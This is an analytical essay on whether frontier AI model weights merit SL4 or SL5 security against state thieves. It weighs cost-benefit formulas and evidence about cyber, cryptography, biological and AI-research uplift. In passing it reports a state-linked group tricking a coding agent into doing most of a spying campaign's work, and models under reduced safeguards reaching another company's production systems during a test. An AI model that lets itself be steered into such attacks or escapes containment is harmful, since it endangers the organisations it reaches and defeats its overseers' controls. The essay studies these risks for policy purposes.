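The table doesn't cover the ability to carry out cyberattacks, which is the capability China's security minister complained about. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, notes that the older policy listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment and that Anthropic gave no reason for dropping them. Williams and Freund guess that the company no longer thinks these operations are likely to lead to a catastrophe. A state might well steal a model for its cyber abilities anyway, so a developer that followed the table exactly could still have only about SL3 security for a model that states badly want.

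Anthropic's own commitments are weaker than its recommendations. It promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections, but since May 2025 that standard has not covered threats from sophisticated insiders or state-compromised employees. If Anthropic is about to develop a model that crosses the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong safety argument. That promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can show strong protections for such models, it promises to match those protections.

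### Will anyone use the option?

Nevo's diagnosis is a problem for his proposal. If competition and harms that fall on others keep companies from investing in security, the same pressures will discourage them from activating SL5 once it exists. They may have even more to lose from activating it by then, because the model that needs protecting will be the one that puts them ahead.

The insurance calculation shows how much this matters. Let u be the chance that someone activates SL5 in time when a model warrants it. The condition becomes

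q × u × B > K

With the earlier numbers and u at 25 percent, timely protection would have to be worth more than $40 billion to justify the same $2 billion of preparation. If u is close to zero, almost no preparation is worthwhile.

Anthropic's record is a reason to think u could be low. Its older policy required it to reach what amounted to SL4 before going ahead with sufficiently capable models, with an escape clause if competitors were not taking similar measures. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong measures and could relax them if others didn't match them, but now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them only if others do the same or it has a clear lead. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that he expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". He stressed that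 Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

Defenders of preparation can reply that a rule requiring SL5 is useless while nobody can meet it. Anthropic gave up its stricter approach partly because a single company might find the strongest measures impossible, and it cited RAND's verdict on SL5 as an example. Tested designs and suitable chips would weaken that excuse. They would also make activation cheaper, which should raise u even without a law. If a government required SL5, companies could comply in months instead of years. Nevo's plan allows for such a requirement and would also let government agencies use the tools on models they receive from companies.

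This reply makes a convincing case for preparing, but it doesn't settle who will recognize when to act. Anthropic found its capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. A developer that waits for clear proof will probably activate SL5 too late, especially if activation takes six months.

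Developers also have a motive to see ambiguity where there is none. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic had an incentive under its older policy not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have forced it into costly measures or a pause. Developers would have the same incentive with SL5 if each judged its own models. The option is much more valuable if someone outside the company can decide when to use it. Nevo's plan names the agencies that would build the tools but doesn't give any of them that job.

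## The case that current models do not warrant it

Hardly anyone has argued in print that SL4 or SL5 would be wasted on the models of 2025 and 2026. Most of the material for that case comes from work on other questions, such as whether governments should restrict open-weight models or whether a new model deserved the alarm it caused. Some of these arguments could fail without the others failing, and some are in tension with each other.

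The closest thing to a full statement of this case is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They want governments to reject "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licenses and bans on open-weight models. Tighter security for weights isn't among their examples. They treat the theft of weights as one of the shocks society should be ready to absorb. They agree that military AI is a real concern but leave it out of the essay, so they don't address one of the main reasons a state might steal a model.

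### How much today's models add

Much of the alarm in 2026 concerned Claude Mythos, one of the models that China's security minister later complained about. In April the AI critic Gary Marcus argued for calm in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He noted that Mythos was tested with sandboxing turned off, which removed a defense a real attacker would have to beat. He also argued that open-weight models could already do "a fair amount" of what Mythos did, at least in a simplified setup, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than the models just before it.

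The computer scientist Cal Newport reached a similar verdict in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*. Mythos scored 83.1 percent on a cybersecurity benchmark, up from 66.6 percent for the earlier Opus 4.6, which he called "solid incremental progress". But the failure rate fell by about half, which matters to an attacker. If a break-in took five steps, and a model completed each one as often as it passed the benchmark's tasks, the chance of completing all five would rise from about 13 percent with Opus 4.6 to about 40 percent with Mythos. Real break-ins are less uniform than this, but gains in reliability still multiply over a long chain of steps.

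In May, Marcus discussed a graph from METR, which measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. Mythos had reached tasks that take a human engineer about 16 hours. Marcus pointed out that this figure requires success just half the time, that the tasks cover only software, and that Mythos was close to the existing trend on a broader index.

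These are good reasons to doubt that Mythos was close to general intelligence, but weaker reasons to doubt its value to an intelligence service, because hacking is software work and a hacker can try again. A model that succeeds half the time has about a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts. Attempts are also cheap. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a British government test in which a full attack on a simulated company cost about £65. But the same testers found that current models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, so a few failures might alert the target.

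Woodward and Rogoyski offer a better version of the skeptics' argument. They write that attackers in the campaigns seen so far have used AI to exploit familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and that AI "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound". If they are right, a stolen model would let a state whose staff can already exploit those weaknesses do so faster and more often, but would not give it a new kind of power.

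One of Woodward and Rogoyski's examples fits poorly with this claim. In July 2026 OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards during a test, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Routine security measures offer limited protection against a flaw nobody knows about. Woodward and Rogoyski reasonably blame the people who failed to contain the models, but someone who stole a model to attack others would have no reason to contain it.

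### Comparing the stolen model with the next best tool

Marcus's remark about open-weight models is about marginal uplift. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea in a six-step method for assessing marginal risk, the risk a developer adds by publishing a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

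They also noted that individual hackers and state-sponsored groups have different methods and resources, so an analyst has to say which one the threat comes from. Here is how the method might apply to a leading model of mid-2026 that someone has stolen for hacking:

| Step | A leading intelligence service | A group of five criminals |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | It breaks into foreign networks to spy or prepare for war | It breaks into companies to extort money |
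| Risk without the stolen model | High: it has expert hackers, secret tools, free models and perhaps its country's own | Lower: it has common hacking tools and free models |
| Defenses without the stolen model | Ordinary network security, which it often beats | Ordinary network security, which stops many of its attempts |
| What the stolen model adds | More operations at once, with no developer watching | Skills that the group never had |
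| How easily defenders can adapt | They can find and fix flaws first if they have an equally good model | The same, but small companies are slow to fix flaws |
| Uncertainty | Nobody outside knows how good its secret tools are | The group may never get a copy, or enough chips to run it |

In July 2026, British and American government testers supplied some numbers for the fourth step by comparing Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, with closed American models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, which Woodward and Rogoyski list as a caveat because ordinary customers don't get the models without them. A thief would get the models without those safeguards, so the comparison is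 the right one for theft.

A group with little skill of its own might therefore succeed often instead of rarely. An intelligence service already has people who could get through such a network in about 20 hours, so the stolen model would mainly save them time.

Criminals are not necessarily the greater worry. They have almost no chance of stealing a frontier model by themselves, so they matter mainly if a state loses its copy or passes it on. A small improvement to a large program can also do more harm than a large improvement to a small one. In a hypothetical case, a state that attempts 1,000 intrusions a year and uses the stolen model to raise its success rate from 30 to 35 percent achieves 50 more breaches. A criminal group that attempts ten and improves from 10 to 65 percent achieves five or six more.

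The answer also depends on which state is the attacker. North Korea has skilled thieves and, according to figures RAND cites, allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. Only American and Chinese companies produce frontier models, so a stolen one would probably add more to North Korea's abilities than to China's.

Skeptics can argue that a state doesn't need to steal a model it can rent. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state ran a spying campaign against about 30 organizations without stealing any weights. It tricked Anthropic's coding agent into doing an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. But Anthropic detected the campaign, and it couldn't have monitored one that ran on a stolen copy. Renting has also become less dependable, which makes a stolen copy more valuable. In June 2026 the American government required Anthropic to get a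 license before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner, and the company withdrew them worldwide for a time.

In 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated bug-finding. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Theft threatens that assumption more than publication does, because publication also gives defenders the model. If someone steals an internal model, only the developer and the thief have it.

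### A lead of a few months

In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nuclear nonproliferation was enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to bypass. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI. (Advanced chips are arguably one, and Anthropic's Chhabra thinks they are what holds China back.) Kapoor and Narayanan think that hostile states can match the best models "within months", and they put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most.

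Kapoor and Narayanan were arguing against limits on release and access, but their point carries over to theft. If a free model will soon be as good, the thief gains only a head start. A simple way to express this is

L ≈ d × m

Here m is the number of months before the thief could have had an equally good model anyway, and d is the damage the thief can do with the stolen model per month before then. If d is $200 million and m is six, a theft does $1.2 billion of damage. The hypothetical $1 billion SL4 program from earlier, which cut the chance of theft by 20 percentage points, would then avert only $240 million of expected damage.

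This is a serious argument against spending heavily to protect one model, but it is much weaker against a program that protects a series of them. If the same facilities guarded a new model every six months for three years, they would avert $1.44 billion in losses, and the program would be worth the money as long as its running costs were low. Without such a program, a thief with lasting access to a developer's network could catch up again by stealing each new model.

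The formula also assumes that the damage stops once free models catch up. A state that used its six months to break into another country's power grid, or to speed up its own AI research, would keep what it gained.

Defending against state actors would also slow development. With Aschenbrenner's 10 percent slowdown, a developer would fall six months behind its original schedule over five years. If it led foreign rivals by only six months, it would lose its whole lead, which is as much as it could lose to theft. This argument depends on the 10 percent figure, and it is weak if developers can protect their weights without slowing most of their researchers.

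### Whether anything would stop a determined state

At the extremes, some of RAND's experts thought SL3 was enough, and others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. A skeptic can cite either view against SL5, but not both, because they can't both be true. The two views also have different implications for SL4. If SL3 is enough, SL4 is unnecessary, but if only top-priority operations are unstoppable, SL4 could still stop standard ones.

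The experts mostly agreed about conventional hacking but gave very different answers about eavesdropping, break-ins, attacks through suppliers and human spies. They were particularly divided over side-channel attacks, which pick up secrets from a machine's stray signals, and over whether attackers have large stocks of software flaws that nobody else has found. SL4 and SL5 exist largely to stop methods like these, so expert opinion is least settled on the points that matter most to the decision.

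RAND's pooled scores are a reason to doubt that SL3 is enough. They show eight attack vectors that are probably out of reach for criminals and amateurs but feasible for states. RAND matched each level's measures to the abilities of the attackers that level is meant to stop, so SL3 contains nothing aimed specifically at those eight.

Skeptics can support the more pessimistic view with RAND's list of organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, which includes several American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear program, Google and Microsoft. But the list doesn't show how often strong defenses hold, since failed operations rarely make the news. Many secrets are also much smaller than terabytes of weights, so a thief can get them out more easily.

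The claim that defense is futile is also hard to reconcile with the claim that models soon go out of date. RAND assumes that a top-priority operation takes several years. If a model loses most of its value in six months, its defenses don't have to hold for long. A patient attacker can get around this by breaking in early and waiting for the next model, but that gives the defenders more time to notice the intrusion.

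Uncertainty about whether SL5 would work weakens the case for it but does not rule it out. In the earlier example, SL5 was worth its extra cost if a theft would do more than $100 billion of damage. If there is only an even chance that SL5 works as well as the example assumed, that threshold rises to $200 billion.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to this way of reasoning. They argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Voluntary SL4 meets that standard fairly well, because if the danger is imaginary, the company loses time and money but nobody else loses freedom. Arnold's proposal to classify the best models as state secrets does much worse.

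### Openness

In July 2026 a large part of the technology industry signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a public letter in favor of open-weight models. The signatories include Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. The American government was considering a ban on Chinese models at the time, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by early August and read the letter as an attempt to prevent American limits on open-weight models.

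The signatories argue that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (Brookings, 2026) likewise rejects the idea that open-weight systems are inherently less secure. This supports having open models alongside closed ones, but the possibility of a breach is, if anything, a reason to guard the closed ones better. OpenAI and Google keep their own best models closed. The letter would be more relevant to theft if it led companies to publish models close to the frontier.

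Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to raising the concern that security increases secrecy. They write that when only a few companies have the expertise to build the best models, only those companies' researchers have the deep access that safety research needs. Defending against state actors could leave even fewer researchers with that access, because it restricts access even among employees. This would harm the public whether or not anyone tried to steal the models.

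### Resilience instead of denial

Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm from any source. They want governments and companies to counter hacking by rewarding people who report flaws, fixing those flaws faster and giving defenders AI tools to test their own systems. They favor screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials to guard against biological weapons. Vaccines and treatments also build resilience, since they work regardless of how an attacker learned to make a germ.

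The main advantage of resilience is that it protects against more kinds of attackers. Guarding weights helps only against an attacker who would otherwise have stolen them. A hospital that fixes its software is safer from hackers whether they use a stolen model, a free one, one they trained themselves or none at all.

Kapoor and Narayanan see an encouraging precedent in automated tools for finding software flaws, which have outperformed people for years and which anyone can download. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they could run the tools on their own systems with full access. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were rough, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

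That precedent depends on defenders fixing flaws about as fast as attackers find them. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI systems may already be finding flaws faster than organizations can fix them. If so, defenders benefit from using a new model before attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare. A state that stole the model during that testing would take that time away, so resilience partly depends on keeping the weights secure.

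Resilience also doesn't preserve a country's capability lead. If the main loss from theft is military or economic advantage, patching hospital software won't recover it. Resilience also needs many institutions to act together, which Kapoor and Narayanan concede the American government does badly. A company can at least start protecting its own weights without waiting for anyone else.

### Which arguments survive better models

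The doubts Marcus and Newport raised are about particular models, and will no longer apply once a model can clearly do things that a state's own hackers can't. The argument about short leads depends on the gap between models, so it could still hold however much models improve, as long as free models kept up. It would fail if the leading developers got much further ahead, or if a few months with a stolen model became enough to do lasting damage.

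States would devote bigger operations to stealing more capable models, so a determined state would be harder to stop. But each percentage point of protection would also be worth more, so greater difficulty alone wouldn't be a reason to give up. Secrecy would become a bigger worry, because outsiders would have more reason to check what the developers were doing.

The case for resilience doesn't depend on models staying weak. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct, because defenders must not slow down while attackers speed up. More capable models do weaken the claim that resilience can replace weight security altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that policymakers promote open models cautiously and become better prepared to change course if AI develops differently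 than expected. For weight security, that preparation would have to include secure buildings and suitable chips, which take years to arrange.

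## How much strategic power the models of 2025 and 2026 confer

The damage from a theft depends first on what a state could do with the model. The gravest warnings, such as Arnold's of "a strategic monopoly on global power", imply a decisive advantage, one that would let a major power defeat or coerce another before the other could respond. But a model that confers far less power can still be worth protecting. In the earlier example with invented numbers, SL4 was worth its cost if a theft would do more than $5 billion of damage, which could happen without changing the balance of power.

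Many safety tests measure how much AI helps a novice. A state already has hackers, mathematicians, biologists and laboratories, so a model that would be alarming in a novice's hands may add little to what a state can do. But a model that doesn't help novices can still help experts, who ask it better questions and notice when it is wrong.

### Cyberattacks

The best-known test of a model's hacking ability is a simulated corporate network, built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), that an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model) did so in 6 of 10 in May. With only ten attempts each, the newer version would come out at least this far ahead by luck almost one time in five, even if the two were equally good.

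A simulated network is designed to have a route to the end, while a well-run company may have left none open. Simulations often have no staff trying to find and remove the intruder. If each of the 32 steps carried a 5 percent chance of getting caught, a 60 percent success rate would fall to about 12 percent. Intelligence services also often want to stay inside a network unnoticed for months, which takes different skills from taking it over quickly.

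AISI tested models working alone, but a state would pair the model with experienced hackers who could help when it got stuck. The test may therefore understate what such a team could do.

There is some evidence from real systems. In June 2026 an American official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems within hours, according to The Siasat Daily's *Anthropic AI found vulnerabilities in US govt systems*. Senator Mark Warner had gone further at a hearing, saying that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. But the official who spoke to the Associated Press cautioned that Mythos could not necessarily exploit weaknesses as quickly as it found them, and the NSA declined to comment.

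Even the official's weaker version would interest a foreign intelligence service, since classified systems are among its most valuable targets. But Anthropic ran the test with American intelligence agencies. A foreign attacker would first have to reach those systems, and classified networks are generally not connected to the internet.

In September OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyber capabilities. Under the 2025 version of its safety rules, a model reached that level if it could either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. States struggle with well-defended systems, so this label is more relevant to them than a test of what novices can do. It is still OpenAI's judgment of its own model. In August the company had said only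 that it couldn't rule out critical capabilities, and it was already slowing Astra's release.

Some security professionals think the alarm about these models is excessive. More than 100 experts and company leaders signed a letter asking the government to lift its June restrictions on Anthropic's models. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good", and many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for the same work. The signatories wanted access back and were judging the models' usefulness to network defenders, but their experience suggests that a state without Mythos could get a good part of the benefit from other models.

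The American government's behavior, however, suggests that leading models do confer strategic power. Defense One (2026) describes an executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to qualifying models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The NSA's director decides which models qualify. A related directive tells intelligence and defense agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with the industry. An intelligence service that wants to see every leading model early must expect to learn something from it, though one reason is surely to prepare its defenses.

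A stolen model could be expensive for victims even if it only let a state's hackers work faster and more often. The NotPetya attack of 2017, which Western governments blamed on Russia's military, did an estimated $10 billion of damage. If stealing a model gave a state an even chance of carrying out one more attack of that size, the expected loss would be $5 billion, the point at which SL4 became worth its cost in the earlier example. But the NotPetya attackers had no frontier model, so a future attack of that kind might not need a stolen one.

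None of this amounts to a decisive advantage. To win a war, a cyberattack would have to work at a chosen moment against systems the enemy was watching, and do damage the enemy couldn't soon repair. No public evidence shows that a 2026 model can carry out such an attack on a major power. The enemy may also be using an equally good model to look for the same flaws.

Any advantage may also be brief. In June the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (the Five Eyes) said that hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Fable 5 would become broadly available within the year, according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*. They expected this despite AI companies' efforts to restrict access.

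### Codebreaking

Most secure connections on the internet begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key and check each other's identity. The main methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on math problems that today's computers would take far too long to solve with any publicly known method. A large enough quantum computer could solve these problems quickly, but Metz explains in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that nobody has built one. Governments and companies are preparing by moving to "post-quantum" methods, which rely on different problems.

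AI companies have made two sets of discoveries about this cryptography, and only one is public. The public results would be of almost no use to a state today. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic announced in July that one of its models, working with a human researcher, had found a shortcut that halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method that nobody uses in practice yet.

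On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two post-quantum standards already in use. According to the company's explanation, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, unreleased Claude models found an algorithm that would let a quantum computer solve some of the underlying problems faster than before. The speedup applies only to keys much larger than anyone uses; with ordinary keys, the algorithm is much slower than existing attacks. More than 20 outside cryptographers reviewed the work and still recommended moving to the new standards, because a much less powerful quantum computer could break the older methods.

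The secret discoveries, which matter more, prompted the NSA to warn of a "significant threat" to encryption in an advisory on 2 December. The NSA said that the discoveries affect some cryptography in current use, and it counted existing concerns about quantum computers as part of the threat, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. The NSA issued the calmer joint statement, that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", with the White House's cyber office and CISA, the federal agency that helps protect civilian networks.

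The two assessments are compatible. An attack might be too expensive for criminals, or work against only some systems, and still be a serious intelligence problem if a state could run it on a supercomputer against a few chosen targets.

Caputo, Pantazi and Kay reported in *The world is not ending* (2026) that the mixed messages made it hard even for security experts to judge the danger. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to clear this up in a joint statement, in which they confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed. They don't affect the official post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers.

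The companies did not disclose which methods are weak or whether anyone has built working software that exploits the weaknesses, and press accounts differ on whether it exists. Experts interviewed for Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, had received a private briefing and called the matter "a big deal". He advised people to assume that systems using RSA or elliptic curves could be vulnerable, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Do Not Ignore This* (2026).

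The companies' plans are better evidence than the language they use. OpenAI and Anthropic had expected to take several more years to move their own systems to post-quantum methods, but they now want to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. Cloudflare moved its target from 2029 to 2027. Such changes are disruptive, so people who know at least some of the details evidently take the problem seriously. The changes don't show that a practical attack exists, since hurrying would make sense even if one were only likely to follow.

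#### What a state could do with a practical attack

A state that could break the older methods could read encrypted messages it had already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt once they can, and no later upgrade can protect a message already copied. The state could also impersonate trusted computers, for example by forging the digital signature on a software update.

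Upgrades solve these problems at different speeds. Cloudflare said that 73 percent of browser connections to its network already use post-quantum encryption, so a spy who records that traffic today should gain little from breaking older encryption. But those connections still use older digital certificates to prove who is at the other end. The NSA warned that it may be impossible to update some of the built-in components that devices use to check whether their software is genuine. Owners would then have to replace the equipment.

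The damage could also last longer than the thief's head start. A state that had a practical attack on encryption even six months early could decrypt years of stored secrets before their owners knew to change their plans.

Across the four areas, the best candidate for a decisive advantage is a practical attack that its victims didn't know about. A state that could read a rival's military and diplomatic messages could anticipate its moves in a crisis. The NSA addressed its advisory mainly to people who run classified and military networks. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that it told them to find and remove several methods not approved for government use, so the agency presumably suspects that some of these networks still use them. But nobody has publicly shown that a practical attack exists, and the warnings of December 2026 have already made surprise harder.

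#### The model or the discovery

Guarding a model's weights does little to protect a discovery the model has already made, because a document describing the discovery is much smaller than the weights. Under the limit in the earlier SL5 example, copying the weights would take more than six years, while copying a one-megabyte document describing an attack would take less than two minutes.

For the weaknesses found in 2026, the most urgent asset to protect is therefore the discovery itself. The obvious protection is to let very few people see it, then replace the vulnerable methods so that it becomes useless. The companies are doing both, and are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Even a developer that began building an SL4 facility in December 2026 would be unlikely to finish it before the first replacements are made.

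A thief who stole the weights might also use the model to find the same weaknesses again. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that the ability isn't unique to one model. Every intelligence service can also learn from the announcements that there are weaknesses to find. OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop the models from helping anyone develop new attacks, though a thief could get around the safeguards.

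Still, protecting the weights can only delay adversaries from gaining these capabilities. As the companies point out, "American labs are not the only research labs". The three agencies also expect the capabilities to be widely used, including by America's adversaries, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The delay is valuable because upgrades are slow. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organizations with the most sensitive data or systems to finish their top-priority upgrades by the start of 2031.

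The best argument for guarding the weights is that a state might use a stolen model to find new attacks, whereas a stolen document would give it only one. The new attacks might include some that the developer hasn't found and so can't warn anyone about.

### Biological weapons

The most direct evidence about biology concerns novices. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks. Some could use mid-2025 AI models, while the others had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the whole series, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it.

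If the groups were about equal in size, those figures mean that four people finished in one group and five in the other. The trial therefore provides no evidence that the models helped novices finish, but too few finished to rule out a substantial benefit. It also provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

Anthropic has since concluded that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reaches the company's threshold for known chemical or biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons.

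AI help with known weapons is a good reason to worry about terrorists, but it matters little to a state. A government can hire trained microbiologists, give them a proper laboratory and let them practice for years. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in its secret biological weapons program. A chatbot that can guide a beginner through a known procedure would save such a program some time at most.

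Novel weapons are different because money can't quickly produce the rare experts needed to develop them. A model that could replace those experts would help a country such as North Korea more than it would help the United States or China, which have far larger scientific communities. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for models with this ability. Opus 5.5 doesn't have it, so the biological evidence gives little reason to protect that model against states, at least if the concern is how a state would use it directly.

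Even a new weapon might not be decisive. A contagious disease spreads unpredictably and could return to the country that released it, and a victim with nuclear weapons could retaliate. But the harm could still be enormous, so a model that made such a weapon possible could meet the loss threshold for SL5 even if it didn't help anyone win a war.

### AI research

AI research is the area where a moderate advantage could most easily grow into a decisive one. A state that used a stolen model to build a better one could use the better one to build the next, and eventually pull ahead in hacking, codebreaking and weapons design as well.

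Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the directing while people supervised. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the figures are rough, but they still describe a very fast change. Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress, one of the two ways a model can cross the company's threshold for automated research.

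A simple calculation shows how both findings can be true. If AI takes over a share f of the research work and does it s times as fast as people did, while everything else stays at the old speed, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If Claude led 26 percent of a project's work and did that part instantly, the project would go about 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74 percent would take as long as before. To double the pace, AI would have to take over at least half the work. The real speedup could be higher, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, since people have to check what Claude does.

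If a stolen model let a state do research at 1.35 times its normal speed, six months of use would produce roughly eight months of progress, a gain of about two months. Even that gain assumes the state had enough chips to run the model and could fit it into its research as well as Anthropic has.

The gain would grow if better models made research faster and faster research produced better models. How much it would grow depends on the strength of this feedback, r, which is the further percentage gain in research speed that eventually follows from each 1 percent gain. If r is 0.2, an initial gain of 10 percent grows to 12.5 percent and stops. If r is 1 or more, each gain produces another at least as large, and progress accelerates until something else, such as chips, runs short. Cunningham and colleagues argued in September 2026 that the feedback loops were still weak, which would keep a thief's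 gain from growing much larger.

If better models could do 90 percent of the work almost instantly, the same formula gives a tenfold speedup, and six months with a stolen model would be worth about five years of ordinary progress. The real gain would probably be smaller, because experiments take time and computing power. But the value of a stolen model rises slowly while people still do most of the research, then very fast as AI takes over their last tasks.

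Developers may not get a clear warning before that happens. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. The company used both models heavily for coding and other work and saw signs that models were getting faster at automated research. It was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

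Anthropic said the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, so Model 2 is not evidence of runaway progress. But the best model for AI research may be one its developer never sells, in which case outsiders will know little about how much harm its theft would do. Daily Sabah reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called in December for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. He also warned against letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight.

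### How the evidence changes by year

Public evidence shows that the models of 2025 were useful tools and that those of 2026 have abilities an intelligence service would want. It does not establish a decisive advantage in any of the four areas. The forecasts for 2027 are much less solid than the test results, and some are expectations without a firm date.

| Area | 2025 evidence | 2026 evidence | What is forecast for 2027 |
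|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Anthropic's coding agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in a spying campaign linked to China | Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated attack in 3 and then 6 of 10 attempts; OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical | The Five Eyes agencies' warning implies that similar abilities will be broadly available by mid-2027 at the latest |
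| Codebreaking | No public AI discovery of comparable importance | OpenAI and Anthropic found undisclosed weaknesses in some cryptography in use; American agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat | American agencies expect adversaries to gain such capabilities but give no date; OpenAI and Anthropic plan to upgrade their own systems by mid-2027 |
| Biological weapons | With mid-2025 models, 5.2 percent of novices completed a laboratory task, against 6.6 percent without them | Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 reaches its threshold for known weapons but not for novel ones | No firm forecast; a model that could replace rare experts would matter most to states |
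| AI research | Google and Microsoft claimed that AI wrote up to 30 percent of their code | Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, without a sustained doubling of pace | Aschenbrenner's 2024 estimate puts AGI in 2027 or 2028 |

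## What a thief gains over a rival who copies, rents or builds

A powerful model may not be worth stealing if a state can get most of the same abilities more easily. The state could wait for a free model to catch up, train its own model on an American model's answers (distillation), rent the American model through an ordinary account, or build a rival with help from stolen research. Theft adds only what the state couldn't get in any of these ways.

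### Waiting for a free model

A rival who waits for open-weight models to catch up loses only time. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on the group's overall capability index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 the group had put the average lag at around three months, according to its *Open-weight models*. Open models have therefore roughly kept pace without closing the gap.

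The lag seems to be longer for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested each model five times on each of 70 short tasks, whose difficulty ranged from a technically minded beginner's level to an expert's. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On AISI's simulated corporate network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for the open models of early and mid-2025. AISI has less confidence in the network result because it has fewer networks than tasks.

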